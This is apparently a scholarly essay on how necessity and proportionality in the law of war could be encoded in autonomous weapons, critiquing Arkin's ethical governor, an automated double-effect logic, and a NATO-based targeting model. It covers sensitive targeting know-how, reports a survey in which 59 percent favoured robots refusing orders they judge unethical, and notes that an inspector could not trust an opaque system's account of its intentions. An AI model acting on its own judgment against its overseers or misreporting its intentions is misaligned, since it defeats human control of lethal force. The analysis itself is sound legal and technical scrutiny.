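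Brehm concludes that a person must be actively engaged in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities. That would exclude the guard robot in the earlier examples, at least if it fires without asking anyone. One could object that a machine would satisfy the requirement to consider the individual if it assessed the threat, the alternatives and the likely injury in each case. The cases about mines do not settle this, because a mine responds only to pressure or a pull on a wire. But the builder of such a machine would have to show that it judges particular circumstances and does not merely sort people into finer categories.

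### Capturing or killing an enemy

Soldiers sometimes have as much control over an enemy as police have over a suspect, and lawyers dispute whether they must then capture or wound him, if they can, rather than kill him. The Red Cross supported such a limit in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which mainly concerns when civilians who join the fighting lose their protection from attack. Part IX states that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary to achieve a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. It draws on the view of Jean Pictet, a Red Cross lawyer, that soldiers should not wound an enemy they can capture, or kill one they can put out of action by wounding.

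The guidance gives the example of an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and uses a phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. He has lost his protection from attack, but if the other side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest him without extra danger. According to the guidance, soldiers need not take additional risks to capture an armed enemy, and the principle would change little in large battles.

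The Israeli Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), a case about the killing of suspected militants in the occupied territories. It held that the army may not kill a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if it can use a less harmful means. The army should therefore arrest and try him where possible, unless the arrest would put soldiers' lives at too great a risk. The Court observed that arrest may be especially practical under occupation, where the army controls the area. It based the rule on the principle of proportionality in Israeli domestic law, so the judgment is weaker evidence of what international law requires of other states.

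W. Hays Parks, a former lawyer for the US Defense Department, rejected the Red Cross position in *Part IX of the ICRC "Direct Participation in Hostilities" Study* (2010). He argued that the experts the Red Cross consulted had met to define direct participation and had no mandate to write rules on how much force soldiers may use. In his view, the law of war has never required soldiers to use the least possible force against a lawful target, and police standards are unsuited to combat.

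Ryan Goodman argues in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013) that the ban on unnecessary suffering and the protection of defenceless enemies, together with the history of these rules, forbid killing when it is plainly unnecessary. He limits this duty to cases where capturing or wounding the enemy would achieve the same military result without greater risk. Michael Schmitt replies in *Wound, Capture, or Kill* (2013) that current law contains no such duty beyond the protection of people who are already *hors de combat*.

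Article 35(2) of the Protocol gives Goodman some support because it covers "methods" of warfare as well as weapons, and killing a man one could easily arrest might count as a method that causes superfluous injury. But it bans only methods "of a nature to" cause such injury, which suggests that the drafters were concerned with what a method generally does, not whether one particular killing was avoidable. The contrast with Article 57 also favours the critics, because states wrote out in detail how attackers must minimise harm to civilians but wrote nothing comparable for combatants. Goodman's position is closer to the philosophers' necessity constraint than to the Protocol's text.

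The disagreement affects what a machine would have to compute. If Parks and Schmitt are right, a weapon that attacks soldiers needs to establish only that its target is a combatant who is still in the fight. If Goodman is right, it also needs a list of alternatives and an estimate of how well each would work, as the guard robot does. Machines may also make the narrow duty apply more often, because the usual reason for not attempting a capture is the danger to the soldiers involved. A ground robot could approach an isolated sentry and order him to surrender without risking the life of anyone on its own side. A loitering munition can only explode or fly on. If the army had a suitable robot nearby and chose to send the munition instead, the munition's user would have a weak case for saying that capture was not feasible.

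### A state's resort to self-defence

Necessity and proportionality also limit a state's decision to use force in self-defence. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) examines whether AI could help leaders apply them. Necessity here means that the state has no reasonable alternative, such as negotiation, to armed force. Roscini prefers the view that proportionality compares the whole response, including harm to combatants, with the aim of repelling the attack.

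Roscini thinks AI could help forecast whether an attack will recur or how much damage a response would do. But armed attacks since 1945 have been relatively few and have happened in very different circumstances, so suitable training data may be lacking. Leaders might also mistake a forecast for a certainty and strike a country that would never have attacked. If AI directs the response, he wants a person to be able to interrupt it, for instance when the UN Security Council takes effective action. His main doubt is whether programmers can translate "reasonable" and "excessive" into code, because their meaning depends heavily on context.

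## Formal models of the constraints for machines

Researchers had been trying to do this for nearly twenty years when Roscini raised that doubt. Their models deserve close attention because anyone who writes a formula has to settle questions that a treaty can leave vague, and anyone else can then put numbers into it and see the result.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out one of the first designs in 2007, during a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin calls it an artificial "conscience" that limits what a robot may do. He hoped that robots with such limits might behave more humanely than people do under great stress.

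The central part is the ethical governor, named after the device that kept steam engines within safe bounds. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) place it between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. In their simulations, the software proposed attacking every enemy it recognised, and the governor allowed, changed or blocked each attack.

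The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as that the target is inside an authorised zone or close to a hospital. It compares these with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if any applies. If none does, it looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without an obligation it holds fire, even if the attack is permitted. Finally, it checks proportionality by searching through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target and does little incidental harm. If it finds no acceptable combination, it holds fire.

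In one simulation, loosely modelled on a real event, an uncrewed aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because the designers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and prohibited attacks on any target near one. If the funeral had been in a field, that prohibition would not have applied, and the safety of any civilian mourners would have depended on the proportionality step. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, counts variation in the meaning of terms among the main obstacles to machines that follow the laws of war, along with the variety of the rules and the demands of global reasoning. The meanings of "near" and "landmark" can vary, but the designers had settled them before the aircraft took off.

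The 2009 prototype's proportionality search began with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and looked for the release position that would do the least collateral damage. It moved on to a less effective weapon only if that damage was still too great for the target's importance. Lazar rejects a very similar rule for defenders because it puts the chance of success ahead of restraint. Suppose a bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying a convoy but will kill two or three passengers in a nearby taxi, while a missile has an 85 percent chance and will kill nobody. If those deaths are acceptable for that target, the governor selects the bomb without evaluating the missile.

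In a similar scene, with a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi, the prototype chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The search order did little to worsen the choice here, because the designers had given the bomb a 90 percent chance of success against a small convoy and the missile only 20 percent.

A table set the limit on damage according to the target's importance. It allowed no incidental harm for the least important targets and even the highest category of harm for the most important, so no number of civilian deaths would have stopped a strike on the most important targets. The designers described the values as hypothetical. But Article 51(5)(b) makes no exception for important targets, so a table used in practice would need a limit for them too.

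Enemy soldiers' lives hardly affect the algorithm's decision. The prototype included combatant casualties in its estimate of damage, but its table of limits covered only incidental harm. If a soldier surrenders or is wounded, the robot treats him as a non-combatant and calls friendly forces to take him prisoner. The algorithm has no step for assessing whether an unwounded soldier could be captured, or how far he is responsible for any threat.

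The design assumes that the robot can distinguish targets accurately and estimate its own uncertainty reliably. Arkin and colleagues conceded that when they wrote, robots could not do this in most situations, though they expected machines eventually to do it better than people. When certainty is below the required threshold, the robot does not fire and can move to get a better view.

They also planned for failure by giving the robot a numerical variable they call "guilt". After each strike, the robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted. If the difference is large enough, the variable increases, and as it passes successive thresholds the robot loses the use of its weapons, the most destructive first. At the maximum, the robot can still scout but may not fire again until people have reviewed the mission. In one simulation, a bomb that the robot expected to harm no civilians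 kills two and badly damages a building.

Disabling weapons as guilt accumulates could stop a faulty robot from repeating a mistake, but only after somebody has died. The designers say they assigned the weights arbitrarily. They also scaled guilt down for important missions, so the same number of deaths would disable fewer of the robot's weapons on those missions. If the robot accurately predicted many deaths, those deaths would add no guilt.

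People can overrule the governor. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the system would explain why it refuses to attack, and two people would then have to approve the weapon's use. In a survey for the same project, Arkin found that 59 percent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical.

### Double effect as a logical test

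*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) starts from a moral principle instead of the law of war. The doctrine of double effect permits an act that has both good and bad effects if the agent does not intend the harm or use it to bring about the good, and if the good significantly outweighs the harm.

They wrote these conditions in a logic that has symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An act passes if:

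- it is not forbidden;
- its net benefit, added up to some future time, is greater than a fixed amount γ;
- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one;
- no bad effect is a means to a good one.

To decide whether a harm is a means to the good effect, the program deletes all its information about the people and objects involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two standard cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one man. If the program deletes its information about that man, the switched trolley still misses the two, so his death is a side effect and the act passes. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a man in front of it. Without him nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means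 and the act fails. The logical checks took about a second in all.

The test gives odd results for defensive force. When the guard robot shoots an intruder, his injury saves the watchman, so we would ordinarily call it a means. But if the program deletes the intruder from the scenario, there is no attack and the watchman is safe, so it would class the injury as a side effect. The shot may well be permissible, but the reason should be that the intruder is liable to it, and the logic has no symbol for liability. The program would treat an innocent woman blocking the only exit from a burning building the same way. If it deletes her, the exit is clear, so running her over counts as a side effect of saving the people behind her, and only a separate prohibition would protect her.

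The condition on net benefit uses the difference between benefit and harm, but the doctrine seems to need something more like a ratio. In the trolley simulations, each death counts as −1 and the threshold γ is 0.5. If one counts each death once, killing 100 bystanders as a side effect of saving 101 people gives a net benefit of 1 and passes. Raising γ to 3.5 would rule that out and still allow killing one person to save five. But it would also forbid saving three people if doing so bruised a bystander's rib, because the net benefit would be just under 3.

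Another difficulty is that compliance with the doctrine depends on the machine's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but only one complies with the doctrine, because the other has learned to like killing dogs and intended to do it. An inspector therefore needs access to the system's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that this makes it impossible to verify a system whose internal workings nobody can examine, since an inspector who asked it about its intentions would have to trust its answers.

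The conditions also apply to one act at a time, without comparing it with gentler alternatives. At one quarter weight, lethal fire by the guard robot had a net benefit of 5, so it would pass at any γ below 5, even though the disabling projectile scored 8.25. Lethal fire fails Lazar's pairwise test for that reason. The informal version of the doctrine adds a condition closer to necessity, that the agent would rather not have to act and that the act is unavoidable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it out of the formal version because it requires counterfactual reasoning, which is hard to compute.

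Their version also cannot handle uncertainty, and it takes the values of good and bad effects as given. *Strength Factors* (2017) proposes an uncertainty system for the same family of logics, and Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, sketch an algorithm to help automate the proofs. Neither would add liability or a comparison with other options to the model.

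### Targeting law as a set of filters

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) stays much closer to what military lawyers do. It takes NATO's targeting procedure, identifies the legal tests that commanders apply at each stage and gives a formula for each test. A commander could delegate all of the tests to the hypothetical system, or only one. For instance, a drone might minimise incidental harm while the commander judges everything else.

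The model has two parts. The first, which may use machine learning, lists the available options, each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and delivery method. It removes options aimed at civilians or at soldiers who are out of the fight. For each remaining option, it predicts the possible results and their probabilities, then scores each result for military advantage and for civilian welfare. A higher welfare score means less incidental harm.

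The model then multiplies each score by the probability of the result and adds the products to get an expected value. If a missile has a 0.7 chance of destroying a radar, for an advantage of 0.9, and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected advantage is 0.63. The model ignores results whose probability is below a set threshold. Suppose the missile also has a 1 percent chance of straying into a school and killing the 300 people inside. The expected toll is three deaths, but with a threshold of 2 percent the model would calculate zero.

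The second part of the model applies explicit rules so that people can check afterwards why an option passed or failed. In the table, M is expected military advantage and C is expected civilian welfare.

| Test | An option passes if |
|---|---|
| Article 57(3) | no other option has the same M and a higher C |
| Proportionality | M ≤ p × C, where p is a fixed coefficient |
| Minimisation | its product M × C is at least as high as that of every other option |
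| Goals | each value reaches the minimum that the commander has set |
| Treaties | it uses no forbidden weapon or ammunition |

An option must pass all five tests. If several pass, the system ranks them by military advantage, and if none passes, no lawful attack meets the commander's goals.

### The printed proportionality test

The proportionality formula does not work as intended, because it treats military advantage as a reason against attacking. With p = 1, an attack with an advantage of 0.9 and a civilian welfare of 0.5 fails because 0.9 is greater than 0.5. An attack with an advantage of 0.1 and a civilian welfare of 0.2 passes, although it achieves far less and harms civilians more. An attack with an advantage of 0.4 and a civilian welfare of 0.5 also passes, but it would fail if its advantage rose to 0.6.

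Zurek and colleagues state the rule correctly in their prose, as a ban on harm that is excessively high compared with the advantage. The same three researchers also state it correctly in an earlier workshop paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers). They divide incidental harm by military advantage and call an attack legal if the result is at most p. The attack with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 does less harm for more advantage than the other attack, so its ratio is lower on any scale of harm, and no value of p could reject it and accept the other.

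The mistake probably arose when they replaced harm with civilian welfare. The 2023 paper describes welfare as inversely proportional to harm. If welfare is 1 divided by harm, the workshop rule becomes

M × C ≥ 1/p.

The printed test compares the two values when it should multiply them. Reversing the inequality sign would not fix it, because with p = 1, an attack with an advantage of 0.5 would then fail if civilian welfare were 0.9 and pass if it were 0.1. The minimisation test still works after the change. The workshop paper chooses the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which is also the option with the highest product of M and C.

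The mistake may be only in the printed formula. A companion paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), reports an experimental verification of such a system, and its software may use a correct rule. But a contractor who copied the formula from the 2023 paper would build a weapon that rejects useful attacks that cause little civilian harm and accepts useless attacks that cause a lot of it. A proof that the software follows the formula would not reveal the problem. In a Brussels presentation, *Risks to IHL Compliance*, Kwik (2026) lists the difficulty of translating humanitarian law into concrete specifications among the risks, and notes that many people lack legal expertise. The error in the formula suggests that legal expertise is not enough, and that someone should also test the rule on a few simple cases.

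Defining welfare as 1 divided by harm can favour an attack that causes more harm on average when results are uncertain. Suppose one attack is certain to cause 2 units of harm, which gives a welfare of 0.5. Another is equally likely to cause 1 unit or 10, which gives a welfare of 1 or 0.1 and an average of 0.55. If the two attacks offer the same advantage, the model ranks the second higher, although it causes 5.5 units of harm on average. Welfare is also undefined for an attack that harms no civilians, because the definition would require dividing by zero. Making welfare fall by a fixed amount for each unit of harm would avoid both problems, but the minimisation test would then no longer match the workshop paper's ratio.

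### Filters that cancel one another

Even with a correct proportionality test, the filters can rule out every option when one of them is lawful. Suppose the commander requires a military advantage of at least 0.7 and there are two options, both proportionate.

| Option | Advantage | Civilian welfare | Product | Minimisation | Goal of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Fails | Passes |
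| Small bomb | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | Passes | Fails |

The small bomb has the higher product, so the minimisation test rejects the large one. The goals test rejects the small bomb because it does not achieve the commander's goal. The system therefore reports that no lawful attack is possible. The large bomb should have passed, because Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, and using a bomb too weak for the purpose can hardly be called a feasible precaution.

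This happens because the system applies all the tests in parallel to the same list of options, so an option that one test rules out can still make others fail a comparison. Suppose an army could release a banned gas into a remote bunker, with two scores of 0.9, or bomb it, with two scores of 0.8. The gas fails the treaty test, but the bomb still fails the minimisation test because the product of its scores is lower than that of the gas. The system therefore forbids the bombing only because the gas was on the list.

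Applying the goals and treaty tests first, then comparing only the remaining options, would solve both cases. But the result would then depend heavily on the commander's minimum. If a third option had an advantage of 0.69 and harmed nobody, a goal of 0.7 would exclude it and leave the large bomb, despite its harm to civilians. Lazar found the same problem with fixed thresholds for a defender's chance of success. His pairwise test would keep the harmless option in the comparison and require the bomb's extra 0.21 of advantage to justify the extra harm.

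The order of the tests also matters in law. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* argues that attackers must exhaust the duties of constant care and precaution before and during the proportionality assessment. A system that runs its tests in parallel does not reflect that sequence, although Zurek and colleagues intend their system to run continuously and reconsider a decision when circumstances change.

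The Article 57(3) test has almost no effect in this model. It rejects an option only if another has the same advantage and a higher civilian welfare. If the advantage is above zero, the other option also has a higher product, so the minimisation test would have rejected the first one anyway. The workshop paper required only approximately equal advantages, which is closer to the treaty's word "similar". With exact equality, a station whose destruction is worth 0.80 and a stretch of railway line worth 0.79 no longer count as alternatives.

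The final ranking also has almost no effect. The minimisation test keeps only the highest product, so more than one option can remain only if there is an exact tie. If one option scores 0.8 and 0.6 and another scores 0.6 and 0.8, both products are 0.48, and the system ranks first the option with the greater advantage, which is also the one that harms civilians more.

### What the scores leave out

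Zurek and colleagues' tests weigh military advantage against harm to civilians, so harm to enemy soldiers counts only as part of the advantage. If one option kills 300 soldiers and another puts the same unit out of action by cutting its fuel supply, the model ranks them equally when their other scores are equal. It also does not account for what a particular soldier has done. The model follows the Protocol in both respects, as its designers intended. They assume that the legal rules already reflect the relevant ethical considerations. A state that accepted the Red Cross position on capturing enemies would have to add another value to the model and a test that uses it.

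The workshop paper lists the duty to warn civilians, but neither version of the model has a component that performs it, and this omission is harder to defend on legal grounds.

Zurek and colleagues hold that the commander remains legally answerable for the attack, however many tests the machine performs. Commanders must know how reliable the system is, roughly how it will behave and how well it would withstand enemy countermeasures. That would be difficult if the system's rules look simple but its scores come from a neural network. A commander could see from a record of the attack that the small bomb beat the large one by 0.48 to 0.45, but still be unable to explain why the small bomb scored 0.8 for civilian welfare rather than 0.7, which would have reversed the result.

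Zurek and colleagues consider the formulas easy compared with the "key technical and moral challenge" of evaluating how much advantage and harm each option would bring. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. It is much less clear whether the death of a health worker is worse than that of a farmer, or whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside. A human commander can make such a choice without assigning numbers, and the law requires only that the choice be reasonable, but the machine needs a score for every advantage and harm.

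They suggest getting the numbers either from a formula that somebody writes or from machine learning on examples that people have scored. Their list of the more specific values that make up military advantage, such as ground gained or disruption to the enemy, draws on a working paper, *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022). According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), one of the working paper's co-authors, Taylor Woodcock, later concluded that software for supporting military decisions currently lacks the capacity for the contextual value judgements that proportionality requires.

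Others worry about how the numbers affect the people who use them. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, warns that such tools may reduce proportionality to a calculation and push aside the judgement and legal reasoning that human control depends on. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces the habit of quantifying such decisions back to the Vietnam War and argues that heavy reliance on computational models may make civilian harm seem normal. These warnings mostly concern software that advises a commander, who can disregard the score, whereas an autonomous weapon that used the full model would act on it.

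Zurek and colleagues consider leaving the scoring to a commander, which would keep a person in the decision but give up much of the machine's autonomy. If the machine does the scoring, people still influence the scores indirectly, because they wrote the formula or labelled the examples. Zurek and colleagues leave for future research whether that amounts to human control over the attack.

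## Measuring harm, military advantage and excess

Zurek and colleagues' model needs a score for civilian harm, a score for military advantage and a coefficient that sets how much harm is excessive. Checking such a system before it is used requires something to compare these numbers with. People can count the dead after an attack, which gives at least a rough check on predictions of harm. It is much less clear how to check the military advantage score or the coefficient.

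### Estimating civilian deaths

Before a strike, the US military prepares a "collateral damage estimate" of how many civilians it would kill or wound, as the human rights lawyer Michel Paradis explained to New Hampshire Public Radio (2023). Broadly, analysts work out how far a weapon's blast and fragments will reach, identify the buildings within that distance and estimate how many people will be inside at that hour. They can then recalculate for a smaller weapon or a different time. Much of this work suits a computer. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, lists blast-radius calculations and casualty-estimation models among the numerical methods that militaries have adopted for targeting.

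Engineers can check the blast calculation by setting off the warhead on a test range, but they have no comparable test for how many people will be in a block of flats on a given night. Suppose the analysts assume 40 residents, the usual number for a building of that size, but families from a neighbouring district have fled there and the true number is 120. The estimate is too low by a factor of three, even though every formula worked as intended.

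Other deaths fall outside the calculation. Dahl points out that a guided weapon can malfunction, and that an army can mistake a refugee convoy for a military one reported in the same area. Analysts who believe that everyone in a convoy is a soldier will predict no civilian deaths in it, so their estimate leaves out the refugees the strike would kill. A blast model also omits indirect harm, such as the deaths of hospital patients after a power cut.

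Militaries seldom publish their estimates for individual strikes, so outsiders can rarely compare them with what happened. Later counts of the dead are often poor too. An opinion article, Deccan Herald's *Indiscriminate or Not, Israel's Gaza Bombing Isn't Smart*, recalls that early news reports put the dead in Romania's 1989 revolution at 60,000, which was eventually revised to around 1,100. Estimates for the Bosnian war ran as high as 280,000 before researchers documented about 97,000. In Gaza, by contrast, the health ministry had recorded 67,075 deaths by 3 October 2025, and Crawford (2025), in *Human Toll in Gaza*, reports that public health experts think this may be a significant undercount of violent deaths. These totals for whole conflicts show how unreliable casualty counts can be, though not how accurate the predictions for single strikes were.

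Even a perfect casualty count would not settle whether a particular prediction was reasonable. If a system gives a 10 percent chance that a strike will kill ten civilians, the prediction could be sound whether or not they die. Only a long series of strikes could show whether such events happen about one time in ten. Investigators also have to disregard hindsight, as Broude and Levy (2019) note in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*. A programmer who labelled past strikes "excessive" whenever many people died would therefore teach a machine the wrong rule.

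### Harm compared with what

A person can end up badly off without anyone having harmed her, so a formal definition of harm needs a baseline that states how she would otherwise have fared.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show that survival rates alone do not measure harm. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who have it. One cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Under either treatment, 80 percent survive, so a program that compares only survival rates cannot distinguish them. But the first treatment harms no one, while the second harms 10 percent of patients, because half of the 20 percent it kills would have recovered untreated.

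Their measure takes a default action, here giving no treatment, and calculates how much worse off the person is than she would have been under it. If *U* is how well things go for her, the harm is the average of

max(0, *U* under the default − *U* under the action taken).

Taking the maximum with zero keeps cases in which she is better off from cancelling cases in which she is worse off. Those gains count separately as benefit. The first treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both have a net gain of 0.3. A decision-maker who gives harm any extra weight will therefore choose the first. The morally weighted harm in Lazar's test similarly counts some injuries more heavily than others.

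A weapon that minimised total civilian deaths would also treat a civilian killed by its own missile exactly like one it failed to save from the enemy. Correcting this requires knowing what would have happened to each person under the default, which nobody can observe because the same person cannot be both attacked and left alone. Richens and colleagues show that outcome data alone are not enough to work this out. It also takes a causal model of the situation, and the accuracy of the harm measure depends on that model.

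Comparing outcomes with and without the action can still mismeasure harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which rebels in one camp are about to kill all the refugees in another nearby. A military drone attacks to protect the refugees but bombs their camp by mistake. Since the rebels would have killed the refugees anyway, the comparison gives a harm of zero, even though almost anyone would say that the drone harmed them.

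Beckers and colleagues get the right answer by borrowing a definition of causation that allows some facts to stay fixed while others vary. The rebels did not kill the refugees. If that fact stays fixed and the bomb is removed, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. The bomb counts as harming the refugees if the outcome is also worse than a "default utility", the level of well-being used as the standard. People may disagree about the default, and Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage of their definition. For example, they think that people who dispute whether a doctor harms a dying patient by ending her life are disagreeing about the right default.

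This flexibility is less welcome in a weapon, because whoever sets the default can choose one under which a deadly attack counts as harmless. Suppose an army can take a district by a ground assault that would kill 20 civilians or by an air strike that would kill 12. The air strike saves eight lives compared with the assault, but kills 12 people compared with not attacking. The first comparison is useful for the duty to minimise harm, which concerns the choice between ways of attacking. The second is needed for the rule on excessive harm, which has to count all 12 deaths. A specification that used the assault as the baseline for both constraints could permit the strike however little military advantage the district offered.

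### Why military advantage has no fixed value

A target's military value depends on the plans of both sides, so it can change even when the target looks the same to a sensor. Suppose an enemy column is due to cross a bridge on Tuesday. Destroying the bridge on Monday may halt an offensive. By Wednesday the column has crossed and destroying the bridge achieves little, and by Friday the attacker may want the bridge intact for its own advance. An estimate of the bridge's value loaded into a weapon on Monday could be badly wrong two days later.

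The value also depends on what else the attacker is doing, as with the six radars covering a valley. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* notes that heavy civilian losses may be lawful if the military gain is critical, and that even minor losses may be unlawful. An error about the campaign can therefore reverse the verdict on proportionality even when the estimate of harm is exact.

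Military advantage also can't be counted afterward the way deaths can. If an army destroys a headquarters and wins the battle a week later, the strike may have helped, or the army may have won despite using its best missiles on it. Measuring advantage, like measuring harm, requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but for advantage the comparison involves thousands of people reacting to one another over weeks. The legal test is only what advantage a reasonable commander would have anticipated, so the obvious way to check a machine's estimate is to compare it with a person's.

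People also have a stake in the estimate of military advantage, and the Israeli jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer warns that they tend to exaggerate it, in a response printed with Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019). In campaigns against terrorism, Kremnitzer would have planners consider how soon the enemy will recover and whether the strike will create new enemies. He also proposes that planners imagine the enemy making a similar gain by attacking them, and ask how many of their own civilians' deaths they would accept as justified. This exercise can expose bias, but it doesn't produce a measurement.

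### Casualty cut-off values

Some militaries have set numerical limits on acceptable harm. The best known is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of civilian deaths considered tolerable given the advantage planners expect from a strike. Dorsey explains that if estimated civilian deaths fall below the cut-off, officers may be able to approve the strike without consulting a higher commander or doing further legal checks. The number can vary greatly with the target. Paradis suggested that the US military might accept one or two civilian deaths to kill an al-Qaeda member plotting an attack, but more to kill Osama bin Laden.

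Dorsey describes the cut-off as a policy of various militaries, most notably the US military, and says that American allies have used it in coalition operations. An Israeli operator told +972 Magazine, in a report that Dorsey cites, that in Gaza the army could, without special permission, accept 20 civilian deaths when bombing anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) says a general quota is impossible, though it notes that some military manuals give maximum ratios. Because a cut-off is policy and not law, a government can raise, lower or abolish it by an order that may be secret, so outsiders cannot easily find out what cut-off, if any, is in an army's current doctrine.

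A cut-off determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is proportionate. Suppose the cut-off is ten expected civilian deaths. A strike expected to kill nine civilians to destroy one parked lorry falls below it but would surely be excessive. A strike expected to kill 12 civilians at an enemy headquarters might be lawful even though it exceeds the cut-off.

Dorsey argues that people stop noticing this difference. The law requires a fresh assessment of each attack, but a fixed number encourages commanders to "rubber-stamp" whatever falls below it. An early figure can also anchor later judgements, keeping them close to it even when new information supports a different conclusion. Commanders who repeatedly accept a computer's recommendation may lose the skill to judge without it. Dorsey adds that these decisions are meant to be hard because lives depend on them, so a tool that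 makes them feel easy removes something valuable.

A cut-off can also restrain force, because junior officers must refer the deadliest proposals to a senior officer they might otherwise never have consulted. The criticism therefore applies most strongly where the number works as a permission. In an autonomous weapon it would almost have to work that way, because nobody would be there to reject the strike on the lorry.

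### Asking experts for a number

If lawyers and officers agreed on what is excessive, designers could use their judgments. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested for such agreement in *Unreliable Protection*, with 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

Each participant read about two attacks in the same war, in which country B has invaded country A without justification. In one scenario, A's army has a brief chance after two weeks to bomb B's main headquarters. In the other, the target is a fairly small air base, and B has two more. Both targets are near a densely populated area. The researchers stipulated that no less harmful method would achieve the same result, so that the answers would concern proportionality and not necessity. Participants who considered the target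 legitimate could say that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, permissible almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, or permissible up to a number they named. They could also decline to answer.

The table uses figures from Statman and colleagues' report in Hebrew and includes only respondents who named a number. The middle half leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of answers.

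| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 deaths | 50 to 500 | 50 deaths | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 deaths | 30 to 200 | 50 deaths | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 deaths | 10 to 100 | 40 deaths | 12 to 100 |

The academics and officers understood the principle. They chose the extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the more valuable target. But they disagreed on how many deaths to accept. If a machine's limit were 100 deaths at the headquarters, at least half of the officers would consider it too permissive, and at least half of the academics would consider it stricter than necessary.

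The spread of answers differed greatly by nationality. For the headquarters, the middle half of answers spanned 950 deaths among American officers and 83 among Israeli officers. Among academics, it spanned 935 for Americans and 115 for everyone else. Americans also tended to name higher numbers, which may explain part of the gap, because people distinguish less finely between large numbers than between small ones. To allow for this, the researchers divided each span by the group's median and treated any result above 1 as too much disagreement. Every group exceeded 1. The lowest result was 1.15, for non-American academics, and the highest was 5.43, for American officers, both for the headquarters. Neither the academics' disciplines nor the officers' combat experience accounted for the spread.

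The researchers also told some participants that the army expected about 30 civilian deaths. This figure influenced the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect among officers. Because officers approve strikes, this slightly eases Dorsey's concern about anchoring, though an estimate in a questionnaire carries much less authority than an official cut-off.

The experiment probably overstates the disagreement about excess itself. Kremnitzer attributes some of the spread to different guesses about how much the attacks would achieve, which the scenarios described only in general terms. Real commanders know more and have staff and legal advisers to argue with. Also, only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers named a number for the headquarters. Still, the top of the academics' middle half is ten times the bottom, so better information would have to narrow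 their range a great deal to give a usable limit.

Amichai Cohen, a professor of law, thinks the treaty's drafters chose a vague word on purpose, and that the rule protects civilians mainly by making armies gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He told the Israel Democracy Institute, for *Study Reveals*, that the focus should move to this process. Designers could check some parts of it, such as whether a drone took a second look before firing, more easily than they could check whether the expected harm is excessive. But a drone still needs a rule for whether to attack when it has taken every precaution and the expected toll is 80 deaths.

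A later article on the experiment, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. This might help in training officers, but it offers little to a programmer, because a machine has no character and the people who deploy it have to make their choices before they know the circumstances.

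### Training and testing without an answer key

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that this method, called supervised learning, requires training data that include the correct output for each input. Whether a photograph shows a tank is a matter of fact, but the label "excessive" on a proposed strike records somebody's opinion. A system trained on the American officers' answers and one trained on the Israeli officers' answers could therefore match their training data equally well and still give different answers about whether to bomb the same building.

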